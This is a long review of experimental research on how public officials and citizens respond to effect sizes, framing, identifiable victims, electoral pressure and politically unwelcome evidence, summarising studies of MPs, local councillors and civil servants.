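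Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. No other feature changed their recommendations by a third as much. But "effect" here means how much a programme changes an outcome, such as the eviction rate, not how many people it reaches. The officials also always saw two programmes together, so the survey can't show whether the comparison made them more sensitive to effect size.

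The survey did find a framing effect. In the housing version, the eviction rate was 6% and the standard deviation across cities was 3 percentage points, so a large reduction could be described as half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points or 25%. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they read the percentage change than when they read either of the other figures. The wording of costs made little difference.

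Spohn and colleagues also found that officials paid little attention to how well the evidence supported an effect. Officials were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme when the evidence came from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They even rated the research as more trustworthy when the effect was large. An exaggerated figure from a weak study might therefore persuade them almost as well as a sound figure. Only 0.7% of the officials invited took part. The study had no public sample, so it is unclear whether citizens would do any better.

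### From programme benefits to catastrophes

Participants in Toma and Bell's study could treat the programmes' benefits as certain. Deaths from a catastrophic risk may never happen, so an official has to judge their probability as well as their number. Officials might respond more to numbers of deaths than to numbers of people helped, or they might dismiss a very large figure as implausible.

Valuing every life equally may also be too low a standard for the largest disasters. Dickert and colleagues argue that when losses threaten the survival of a whole group, it can be right to give each additional life more weight than the last, which makes *b* in their formula greater than 1. An official with an elasticity of 0.33 would fall even further short of that standard.

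In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed research on how people view various social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Economists use this term for preferring frequent small losses to a rare large one when the expected loss is the same. If people did have this special dread of catastrophes, it might make up for scope neglect.

Officials may be somewhat more averse to catastrophes than the public is. In *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions as the general public?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell, 2012), Swedish administrators and citizens imagined they were making policy and chose between preventing one large accident and preventing many small ones, with the same number of lives saved either way. Citizens most often chose to prevent the small accidents, as scope neglect would predict, since 100 deaths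 in one accident feel less bad than 100 separate deaths. Administrators were almost equally split.

The administrators didn't necessarily value lives more consistently than the citizens did. Someone who counts every life equally should be indifferent between the options, and fewer administrators than citizens said they were. The administrators worked in fire and rescue services, so some may have been thinking that one large accident can overwhelm crews and hospitals that could cope with many small ones.

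## Do named victims and personal stories move officials more than statistics?

In three trials with North American officials, personal stories were no more persuasive overall than ordinary briefings and invitations, and in one trial the stories seemed less convincing. None of the trials included members of the public, so they can't show whether stories affect officials differently. The evidence that the public gives more to a named victim is much weaker than it looked twenty years ago.

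An adviser who knows that officials respond weakly to large numbers might describe one person instead. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that many people would donate to a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, but few would react to news that deteriorating hospitals would slightly increase preventable deaths. Psychologists call this greater willingness to help a specific person than an unidentified one the identifiable victim effect.

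### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used the phrase "identifiable victim" for several different comparisons.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the victim is already determined | A charity has chosen which family will get a house | The charity will choose the family later |
| How much readers learn about the victim | A young secretary, hurt while driving to see her parents | An injured "person" |
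| How many victims there are | One sick child | Eight sick children |
| The kind of evidence | The story of one hungry girl | Figures on millions of hungry people |

A charity appeal that replaces famine statistics with a photograph of a named child changes all four at once, so if donations rise, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Officials often encounter these differences separately. A health department deciding whether to fund a drug for one patient is dealing with a determined victim, even if the file contains only a case number. A committee listening to a bereaved witness hears a personal story, although the law it is considering would protect people nobody can yet identify.

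### Why might an identified victim matter more?

In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested four possible causes of the effect. Identified victims are described more vividly, and they are certain to suffer if nobody acts. They also make up a large share of the group at risk, and people usually learn about them after something has gone wrong, when it is easier to assign blame.

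Only the share of the at-risk group that could be saved had a consistent effect. In the first study, 86 people rated the importance of various safety measures. About half (51%) gave a higher rating to a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange than to one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, and 15% did the opposite. The result was similar when another 41 people compared the two programmes directly, so many people seem to endorse this preference on reflection. Describing the victim made no clear difference. In a second study, people cared slightly less about an earthquake victim when they saw a picture of the victim, though this could have been chance.

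On this account, a child trapped in a well is a group of one, so a rescue saves 100% of those at risk. This resembles the finding that people valued saving 4,500 refugees more in a small camp than in a large one. The preference could have a simpler explanation, since a programme that eliminates every death at an interchange may look more effective or believable than one that prevents 25 deaths in 50,000.

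Whoever drafts the briefing can often choose the size of the group. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the 10% of the population susceptible to it with one that kills 10% of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Both kill the same number of people, so it is hard to justify prioritizing one over the other.

The second study also asked 114 airport visitors to imagine running a hospital with a tight budget. Some read that they had refused an expensive experimental treatment for a child with lead poisoning, and others that they had refused to pay for lead tests for all local children. Either measure had a 0.1% chance of saving a life, and a child died in both cases. People who had refused the treatment felt more responsible for the death, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This is the identifiable victim effect in people imagining an official's job,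 but real administrators, who regularly refuse such requests, may feel differently.

### Experiments with donations

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied only whether the victim had already been determined. They gave students $10 each, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with one who had lost it, identified only by a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave an average of $3.42, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

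The researchers then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate some of the $5 they had earned for completing a survey to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for needy families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later, but it never said which family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had not.

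These differences come to about 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. The second was only just statistically significant.

The best-known experiments compared a story with statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey and then asked them to donate to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

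| Appeal | Average donation without the lesson | Average donation after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone and $1.43 when they also saw the statistics. People who did arithmetic beforehand also gave less to Rokia than people who answered questions about feelings, but the two groups' donations in response to the statistics did not differ significantly. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for many.

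### How secure is the effect now?

A meta-analysis of 41 effects from studies conducted up to 2015 found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. If donations typically vary by about $2 around their average, this correlation amounts to a difference of roughly 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 difference between the appeal about Rokia and the one that used statistics. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single victim. It was −0.09 when the appeal identified a group, which suggests that identifying a group might reduce help, though this result was not quite statistically significant.

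Even the correlation of 0.05 is probably too high. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed these studies and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones. After adjusting for it, they estimated a correlation of 0.002. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

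Maier and colleagues also repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics in a preregistered experiment, with the plan published in advance. Identifying the victim explained almost none of the variation in donations (at most about 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original experiment.

The evidence is mixed on whether people help one victim more than many. In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov found that identifying a single sick child raised contributions considerably, but identifying a group of eight had little effect. When another team later repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans instead of the original 120 people, neither the number of children nor identifying them made a detectable difference. However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, concluded that people tend to help less as the group of victims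 grows.

These results don't directly contradict Small and Loewenstein's experiments on determined victims, which the meta-analysis of 41 effects left out. But those two experiments were small, and none of the studies described here is a large replication of them. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a name and a photograph reliably move citizens, or to treat an official who ignores them as unusually rational.

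### Stories and data in briefings for officials

In 2009, in the first of the three trials with officials, Ross Brownson and colleagues sent briefs on cancer prevention to American state legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch officials. Each brief centred on either a story or data, and included figures for either the whole state or the local area. Of the officials invited, 291 (35%) responded.

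*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, reports that officials rated their likelihood of using the brief at an average of 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, whether it centred on data or on a story. But legislators found the data brief with state figures most useful, while staff preferred the story brief with state figures. Among executive officials, the versions did not differ significantly.

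*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a 2020 review, repeats the finding that staff prefer stories and legislators prefer data. That finding would be a risky basis for a lobbying strategy, because only about 24 people were in each combination of the three kinds of official and four versions of the brief. The p-values were 0.018 for legislators and 0.041 for staff, both above the strict threshold of 0.017 for testing three groups. The review also cites two other studies that found testimony or description about as effective as data, especially when the people concerned were sympathetic.

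A larger trial gave less support to stories. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 331 elected local officials in the United States to read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The story brief contrasted the daily lives of people in two neighbourhoods, one with only single-family houses and one that mixed homes with other uses. The "risk-framed" brief presented data through simple comparisons and pictures, which is different from framing the same result as a gain or a loss. Another brief combined the two.

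| Brief | Gave a strong reason to act | Affected the reader emotionally | Likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 59% | 26% | 43% |
| Risk-framed | 52% | 28% | 47% |
| Story | 32% | 39% | 37% |
| Story and risk-framed | 42% | 36% | 40% |

Only the differences in the first column are larger than chance would explain. Officials who read the story brief were 27 percentage points less likely than readers of the usual brief to think it gave local governments a strong reason to act (95% confidence interval about 12 to 41 points). More of them reported an emotional reaction, but this difference could be due to chance. A story may therefore make an official sympathetic without providing an argument to use in a council meeting.

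The effect on intended use is less certain. Intended use was 6 points lower for the two briefs with stories, taken together, than for the two without, with an interval from 17 points lower to 4 points higher. A large benefit from stories is therefore unlikely. But only about 4% of the officials invited finished the survey, and zoning is an undramatic subject in which no one is in danger.

Dodson and colleagues recommend including local data because officials who said such data influenced their priorities were much more likely to say they would use the brief. But the trial did not randomly vary whether briefs included local data, so this difference between officials doesn't show that adding local data makes a brief more persuasive.

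### Invitations and emails

In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured what officials did, rather than what they said in a survey they would do. They invited 263 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing on how policies affect women and men differently. About three-quarters were elected, and the rest were senior civil servants, advisers and analysts. Half the invitations included the stories of two women, one disadvantaged by a housing policy and one helped by a job-training policy.

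Of the 133 people who received the stories, 4 attended (3.0%), compared with 10 of the 130 who didn't receive them (7.7%). Bochon and colleagues had predicted that the stories would increase attendance, and they call the result a small backfiring effect. With only 14 attendees in total, though, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation, so the difference arose between accepting and attending.

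Practical obstacles may have mattered more than the content of the invitations. When the organisers telephoned people who had not replied, some were travelling for work and others cited the land hunting season. Some city councillors had assistants who monitored their email but could not accept invitations for them, so these councillors may never have read the invitations or any story in them.

In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle and colleagues emailed American state legislators about child maltreatment. They varied whether the emails gave state or national figures and whether they included the cost to public services, but did not test a personal story. Kaylyn and Daniel Schiff have tested stories in emails to state legislators about AI policy.

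None of the three trials that used stories gave officials the standard choice between helping an identified victim and helping unidentified ones. An experiment could ask health officials and citizens to divide the same budget between a treatment for one known patient and a prevention programme expected to save one unknown person. A second version could add the patient's name and photograph without changing anything else. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of knowing that the money will help a particular person from the effect of seeing that person's name and photograph.

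Such an experiment would have to be very large to detect a difference between officials and the public in the effect of description. If the effect on the public were a correlation of 0.05, as in the unadjusted meta-analysis, and there were no effect on officials, researchers would need about 6,300 officials and as many citizens for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times as many officials as POLPOP II reached.

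### Populations and constituents

There is a good argument that officials should be less affected by individual cases than citizens are. Most of the risks they regulate threaten people nobody can identify in advance, and money spent on one patient is unavailable for others. Their briefings also usually contain figures, and in Small and colleagues' experiments, figures reduced donations to Rokia without increasing concern for other victims. If officials react the same way, experience with statistics could make them more even-handed by reducing their concern for named victims.

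Elected officials also deal with individual constituents as part of their job. In Dodson and colleagues' survey, 92% said constituents' needs or opinions were important in deciding what to work on, and the same share said this about data on local impact. *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators* argues that stories can make an abstract problem human and show how people's lives are affected by circumstances that a policy could change. A councillor who hears from a flooded family may also learn that a drain has failed, which a national flood statistic would not show.

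The two arguments may apply to different stages of a decision. A constituent's case could get a problem onto an official's agenda, while costs and expected benefits decide what happens next. The trials give the first argument slightly more support, because stories did not make officials more willing to use a brief, and in one trial they weakened the case for action. But neither Dodson and colleagues nor Bochon and colleagues varied whether the person in the story was the official's own constituent, and a constituent's story might have an effect that a stranger's doesn't.

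If officials do respond to identified people, they won't always become more cautious about risk. Jenni and Loewenstein note that opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement could name workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only estimate how many jobs it would create. Similarly, employees of a factory that a safety rule might close can speak to a minister, but the people whose lives the rule would save don't know that they are the ones it would save.

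### Laws named after victims

Many American laws carry a victim's name. Megan's Law, which requires authorities to inform communities about sex offenders, is named after Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old murdered in New Jersey in 1994. Such laws alone can't show whether one identified victim can move a legislature when statistics can't, because they include only the named bills that passed. One would also have to count the named bills that failed and the similar bills that passed without a name.

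Even if bills named after victims passed more often, the names might not have changed how legislators judged the risk. A widely reported death can change what voters want, and a legislator who isn't especially moved by the victim's story may still support the bill to avoid looking callous. Sponsors may also attach names to bills that already have enough support to pass.

A case can also give officials new information. A murder may expose a gap in the law, and a parent's testimony about a child's conversations with a chatbot may reveal a danger that regulators had not considered. An official who changes their mind because of that information isn't showing the identifiable victim effect.

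Advocates on either side of a bill can often find a sympathetic person whose story supports their position. In the 1990s, supporters of "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, described victims of violent crime whom such a law might have protected, while opponents described relatively harmless offenders who would spend their lives in prison. An experiment could isolate the effect of a victim's name by giving legislators and citizens the same bill and the same account of the case behind it, but titling the bill with either the victim's name or a neutral phrase.

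## Do elections, blame and party conflict change how officials respond to a risk?

Political pressures affect what politicians do about a risk, though it is less clear whether they change how much wording sways them. In one experiment, reminding politicians that they were accountable made those who wanted another term more willing to gamble. In another, learning what their voters thought changed how Belgian MPs intended to vote.

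Researchers have mostly studied the effects of elections, blame and party conflict on politicians alone, because citizens answering a survey have no seat to lose or party leadership to obey. These studies can show that a pressure matters to politicians, but they can't measure how differently politicians and the public respond.

### Reminding politicians about voters

Sheffer and Loewen gave a modified version of the disease problem to 440 serving local politicians in the United States. Describing the results as gains or losses changed the politicians' choices, as it had among MPs. The researchers also reminded some participants that such decisions are public and can affect elections. The reminder made politicians more willing to gamble, but only if they were interested in running again.

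Politicians may choose the gamble to avoid blame, even though that motive would be expected to make them cautious. Voters may recoil from a plan that accepts 400 certain deaths, whereas a politician whose gamble fails can partly blame bad luck.

The reminder changed politicians' overall appetite for risk, but not necessarily their sensitivity to wording.

The reminder showed a clear effect only among politicians seeking re-election. This may be because those who are leaving have no votes to lose, or because there were too few of them to show an effect. If 330 of the 440 politicians wanted to run again and half of each group saw the reminder, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points for those running and 19 points for the others. A 15-point effect would then be clear among those running but could easily go unnoticed among the others.

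*Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias* (Sheffer, 2019) examines whether male and female politicians respond differently to accountability. Sheffer found a statistically significant effect among men but not among women. Here too, that alone does not establish that the two groups differ.

### Confidence about the next election

Some theories of democracy hold that politicians take more risks when their seats are safe. *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* (Sheffer and Loewen 2019) tested this idea with 139 of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli MPs who had answered the disease problem. Accountability had no clear effect. In the online appendix, Sheffer and Loewen report that 53% gambled when they imagined voting in their own parliament's health committee, and 56% when they imagined that Germany faced the disease.

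MPs who were more overconfident about re-election gambled more, but MPs in safer seats did not. The researchers measured overconfidence by estimating each MP's electoral safety from past results and subtracting it from the MP's own confidence of re-election. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was about 0.74 and average safety about 0.5, so the typical MP was considerably overconfident.

In one version of the analysis, raising an MP's overconfidence by 0.1 increased the odds of choosing the gamble by about 26%. For an MP with a 50% chance of choosing the gamble, that would raise the chance to about 56%.

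This doesn't show that overconfidence causes risk-taking, because an optimistic person might expect both to win the next election and to be lucky with the gamble. The result also weakened when the researchers replaced their estimate of electoral safety with whether the MP won re-election (p = 0.18). Some of the "overconfident" MPs may have known something about their prospects that was not reflected in past results.

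*Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites* (2025) finds that Swedish local politicians also substantially overestimate their parties' chances of winning office.

An approaching election might also make politicians favour quick fixes. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) tested this in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* by asking more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians what to do about a dilapidated bridge. They could repair it quickly, which would keep it open for another ten years, or replace it with one that would last at least 60. The new bridge would take five years to build and disrupt traffic in the meantime. Many safety measures involve a similar choice, because people bear the burdens before they see the benefits.

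Most politicians chose the new bridge, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that the timing of the next election affected their choice. In a simple comparison, support was about 2 points lower for each year closer the election was, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for politicians' personal characteristics or compared the same politicians over time. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so elections may matter more in places where incumbents often lose.

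Politicians' beliefs about voters were a better predictor. Those who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focused on the long term. The researchers did not randomise these beliefs, and politicians who think ahead may assume that voters do too. But if the beliefs affect decisions, evidence that voters would accept short-term costs could persuade some politicians to support a safety measure.

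### Feeling trusted, and following the party

Politicians might also take bigger risks if they think the public trusts them enough to forgive a failure. Weinberg (2023) tested this in *Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*. In the winter of 2020–21, 128 MPs from the United Kingdom, Canada and South Africa each made three decisions.

The first decision was a free vote on a version of the disease problem. In the second, MPs decided whether to speak on television in favour of a new protest movement. Doing so might help or hurt their party in the polls. In the third, they voted on an economic package that their party had told them to oppose, and which might improve or worsen unemployment and the deficit. For the last two decisions, Weinberg created the gain and loss versions by describing the current situation as better or worse than expected.

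| Decision | Risky choice | Gain version | Loss version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an epidemic | Choose the gamble | 12% | 58% | 46 points |
| Television appearance | Support the protest movement | 47% | 55% | 8 points |
| Economic package | Defy the party | 33% | 38% | 5 points |

Only the first difference is larger than chance would explain. It is also somewhat larger than the 39-point effect among MPs in 2014, perhaps because Weinberg's participants had spent most of a year governing through COVID-19.

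Framing had a small effect on the third decision. One British MP explained that decision by writing "it is a whipped vote!", meaning that the party had told its MPs how to vote. But the effect was also small for the television appearance, where there were no such instructions, so the results don't show that party instructions stop framing from working. Both tasks changed what MPs had expected instead of rewording the same outcomes, and the MPs' opinions about protest or public spending may have mattered more. A better test would give MPs the same epidemic decision with and without party instructions.

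The margins of error for the two smaller effects are 17 or 18 points, so moderate effects are still possible. In the economic decision, MPs with safe seats were more willing to defy their party, though this result was only just statistically significant.

To measure trust, Weinberg asked the MPs how far they agreed with statements about themselves, such as that the public thinks they forget their election promises. He expected trust to make MPs bolder and distrust to make them more cautious. The results fitted these predictions only in part:

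- In the epidemic decision, MPs who felt more trusted gambled more in the gain version, as expected, but less in the loss version. Wording therefore seemed to affect them less than it affected their colleagues.
- In the economic decision, MPs who felt more distrusted took fewer risks in the loss version, as expected, but more in the gain version.
- In the television decision, neither feeling made a clear difference.

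Weinberg suggests that trusted politicians have more goodwill to lose, which could make them careful when things are already going badly. Politicians who feel distrusted may have less reason to fear blame and more to gain from a success.

These explanations were proposed after the results were known and need testing with more MPs. Only seven MPs chose the gamble in the gain version of the epidemic decision, too few to say much about how trust affected that choice. Weinberg also tested whether trust, distrust and a sense of being closely watched each changed the effect of the gain and loss versions in each of the three decisions. Two of these nine tests were significant at the 5% level, but neither would pass a strict correction for running nine tests. Because he measured feelings of trust instead of randomising them, some other difference between MPs could explain any apparent effect of trust.

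MPs in all three countries felt more trusted than distrusted, although surveys there had found that public trust in politics was low or falling. Ministers may therefore overestimate how readily voters will forgive a failed gamble, just as many MPs overestimate their chances of re-election.

### Blame, and avoiding the decision

Politicians given the disease problem have to choose one of two programmes. In office, they can also commission a review, leave the matter to an agency or wait until after the election. Experiments that don't offer these options may miss an important way blame affects decisions about risk.

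In *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, Dynes and Fox (2020) studied this behaviour using a 2014 survey of elected US municipal officials, of whom 5,370 answered at least some questions. Participants read about Mr Jones, a fictional councillor three months from re-election, whose council had to decide whether to turn a green space into shops. In one version, his constituents were split 51 to 49 over whether to prioritise green spaces or development. In others, they favoured one or the other by 80 to 20.

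Mr Jones could have the council vote two months before the election. In some versions his alternative was to leave the decision to a zoning commission, and in others it was to postpone the decision until after the election. The researchers asked some officials which option would give him a better chance of re-election, and others which he would be more likely to choose. They didn't ask officials what they would do themselves, because few would want to admit to dodging a vote.

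Dynes and Fox's results strongly suggest that local politicians are more likely to delegate or delay decisions when their constituents are evenly split. The researchers call this a "no-win" situation because a politician may lose more support from the losing side than they gain from the winning side. The officials believed that delegating or delaying would reduce blame from the losing side. They also said that such situations are common and that politicians often handle them this way.

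Officials' predictions about Mr Jones may differ from what they would do themselves, and a dispute over a green space is much less serious than an epidemic. Still, delay could be the worst response to some risks. If a politician facing the disease problem puts off the decision until the outbreak, neither programme will be in place and all 600 people may die. An adviser who compares two safety measures should therefore also say what would happen if the government did nothing for a year.

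Describing public service figures in negative terms, such as "targets not met", made American professionals judge agencies more harshly. Such wording may have a further effect on politicians because it makes people ask who is to blame.

Nielsen and Baekgaard, Nielsen and Moynihan, and George and colleagues have all studied how politicians use such figures. It is hard to tell whether politicians react to poor results because they pay more attention to bad news in general, which psychologists call negativity bias, or because they worry about being blamed. One way to separate the two is to vary whether the politician's own party was running the service when the results were poor. Negativity bias should appear in either case, while fear of blame should be strongest when the politician's party was in charge.

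### Which messages do politicians read?

A warning can only influence politicians who read it. Walgrave, Sevenans, Van Camp and Loewen tested how emphasis framing affects the attention of MPs, party leaders and ministers in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In the experiment, which PoliSciData summarises in *How Framing Steers What Politicians Pay Attention To*, the politicians saw short descriptions of issues and rated how likely they would be to read the full information.

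Politicians gave more attention to a conflict between political parties, or between government and opposition, than to an equivalent conflict outside politics. They were also more interested in a problem when politicians were described as responsible for it. Opposition politicians paid more attention to conflict in general than to consensus, but government politicians mainly reacted when the conflict was political.

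To take an invented example, the headline "Opposition accuses minister of ignoring flood warnings" would probably get more attention from politicians than "Engineers disagree about flood defences". This could be rational, because politicians can learn from the first headline that they may soon have to answer questions about floods.

The experiment had no public sample, so citizens might find political conflict just as interesting. It also measured what politicians said they would read, not whether they agreed with it. Presenting a danger as a fight between parties might get more politicians to read about it, but it could also encourage them to take their own party's side. That would be a serious drawback if the parties do not yet disagree about the danger.

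### Do politicians follow public opinion when they learn about it?

Politicians can change their opinions considerably when they learn what their voters think. Sevenans (2021), in *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians’ Opinions and Behavior*, asked 151 Dutch-speaking Belgian MPs about a policy that 72 to 75% of their party's voters supported. The policy differed by party, and Green MPs, for example, were asked whether all convicts should serve their full sentences. Sevenans told a random half that more than 70% of their party's voters were in favour.

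| Measure | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Own support for the policy (0 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| How they would argue within the party (−3 against to 3 in favour) | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Would vote for the policy in parliament | 18% | 53% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 35-point rise in intended votes is about 21 to 49 points, by a rough calculation. The information was new to many MPs, since half of those who weren't given it thought most of their voters opposed the policy.

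Sevenans found that many MPs changed their own opinions of the policy after learning something new about voters. She estimates that these changes account for 58% of the effect on intended votes, and compares them with the way citizens adopt the positions of the parties they support. The information gave MPs little direct evidence about whether the policy would work, so an MP could reasonably have voted differently while still thinking the policy a bad idea. Because the MPs received new information, this is not an equivalence framing effect.

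That estimate is less certain than the main result. Sevenans randomised the information but not the MPs' opinions, so other factors that affect both opinions and votes could distort the estimate. MPs also gave their opinions just before saying how they would vote, and may have wanted to sound consistent. Belgian MPs nearly always vote with their party, so the intended votes mainly show what they would like their party to do.

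Kalla and Porter found a much less encouraging result in the United States, where they offered state legislators information about public opinion and most never opened it. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the same process. The Belgian MPs completed the survey with an interviewer present and the information on the screen in front of them, whereas the American legislators had to choose to look at it.

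The average effect of a briefing depends on how many legislators read it and how much it changes the views of those who do. If a message raises support by 35 points among legislators who read it, but only one in ten reads it, average support rises by 3.5 points. The overall effect could be smaller still if the legislators who open the message already follow public opinion closely.

Other differences may matter too. Sevenans gave MPs a single figure about one policy, describing the views of their own party's voters. She chose this group because Belgian politicians depend more on party voters than on a local district. She also notes that politicians tend to discount the views of individual constituents who disagree with them, but find a majority of their own voters harder to dismiss.

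Nationality alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. Sevenans describes an earlier experiment in which Butler and Nickerson sent opinion data to a random half of the legislators in New Mexico's lower house. The legislators were about to vote on how to spend a budget surplus, and those who received the data were 10 to 30 percent more likely to vote in line with public opinion. So American legislators can respond to such information, at least when they are about to make a decision it bears on.

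Timing, the number of topics and the effort needed to see the results may each explain part of the difference. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving similar legislators the same poll results through a link, with the main figure in the message itself, or in a short meeting. Half of each group would get the results just before a relevant vote, and the rest several months earlier.

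## Do officials change their minds when evidence contradicts them?

Belgian MPs often changed their opinion of a policy when they learned what their voters thought of it. Officials also respond to evidence about whether a policy works, at least when the subject isn't politically divisive. On divisive subjects, politicians misread unwelcome figures about as much as the public does. The two groups differed most clearly when they had to justify their answers, a requirement meant to reduce this misreading. It made Danish politicians more biased but seemed to make the public less so.

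Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. It is hard to detect in ordinary political arguments, because someone who rejects a study may have a good reason, such as better evidence elsewhere. Researchers therefore use tasks in which the figures support only one answer.

### Reading a table of results

Dan Kahan and colleagues devised the best-known of these tasks. Participants see the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream and say whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse.

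| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who didn't use it, so the cream seems to have done harm. Comparing only the 223 with the 107 makes the cream look effective, because the trial had many more users than non-users. Comparing the 223 users who got better with the 75 who didn't is also misleading, because it ignores how many rashes clear up on their own.

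Other participants see the same numbers with labels from a political dispute, such as gun control. The researchers also swap the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer suits one political side in one version and the opposing side in the other. If people judged the table on its merits, their politics would not affect whether they got it right.

Banuri and colleagues gave the skin cream table to some of the World Bank and DfID staff who had answered their disease question. The rest saw a table about the minimum wage, which counted the localities where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen. Sixty-five percent of those shown the skin cream table read it correctly, but only 45% of those shown the minimum wage table did, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

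Staff were more likely to misread figures that contradicted their views on inequality, which they rated from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as incentives). Among staff shown that a higher minimum wage had reduced the incomes of the poorest, the most egalitarian were 6 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than those with neutral views. Among staff shown the opposite result, those who most favoured income differences were 7 points less likely to be correct than those with neutral views.

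This pattern is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the 20-point difference between the two tables. The minimum wage table may have been harder, since it described a reform in many localities instead of a familiar kind of medical trial. But difficulty can't explain why the same political views helped staff with one version and hindered them with the other. Those views had a modest effect, about 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the scale.

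Staff with economics degrees were about 7 points more accurate than others, but their training showed no sign of reducing the effect of the minimum wage labels.

When economists at the DfID retreat discussed the minimum wage table in pairs, their accuracy rose by 12%. Nobody repeated the task alone, so some of that gain may have come from seeing the table a second time. All the tables at the retreat were about the minimum wage, so the economists may also have corrected each other's arithmetic without becoming less influenced by their politics.

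### Danish councillors and citizens

Banuri and colleagues did not test the public, but Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave similar tasks to 954 Danish local councillors and 1,006 citizens. In one task, participants compared parents' satisfaction with two schools. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77% at the first.

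Some participants saw the schools labelled "School A" and "School B", while others saw "public school" and "private school". The second pair of labels is political because Danish parties have long disagreed about whether private providers should deliver public services. With the neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the political labels, accuracy depended heavily on whether people liked the answer. The shares below, calculated from the study's regression results, are for people at the two ends of the scale of support for public services.

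| Better school | Group | Correct, strongest supporters of private provision | Correct, strongest supporters of public provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Councillors | 98% | 56% |
| Private | Citizens | 87% | 40% |
| Public | Councillors | 42% | 92% |
| Public | Citizens | 25% | 90% |

The two political sides differed by 41 to 50 points among councillors and 47 to 65 points among citizens. Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between councillors and citizens in the effect of political attitudes, either in this task or a similar one about road maintenance.

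Some of these errors may have been reasonable. Only 56 parents had rated the better school, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. A councillor who had other reasons to think public schools were better might have relied on those, although the question asked for a judgement based on the table. If this explains the errors, councillors should become less biased as the evidence gets stronger.

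A third task tested this by showing participants recovery figures for patients treated by a public or a private rehabilitation provider, covering one, three or five kinds of treatment. The same provider had the higher recovery rate for every treatment, at about 83% to 75%. With one treatment, the difference is only about twice its standard error, but with all five it is more than four times, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

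The councillors became more biased with more evidence. When the private provider was better, accuracy among the strongest supporters of private provision rose from 77% with one row of evidence to 92% with five. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, it fell from about 50% to 42%. That fall could be due to chance, so the extra evidence may not have made them less accurate, but it clearly did not persuade them. The gap in accuracy between the two groups grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. It grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, although that increase was not statistically significant.

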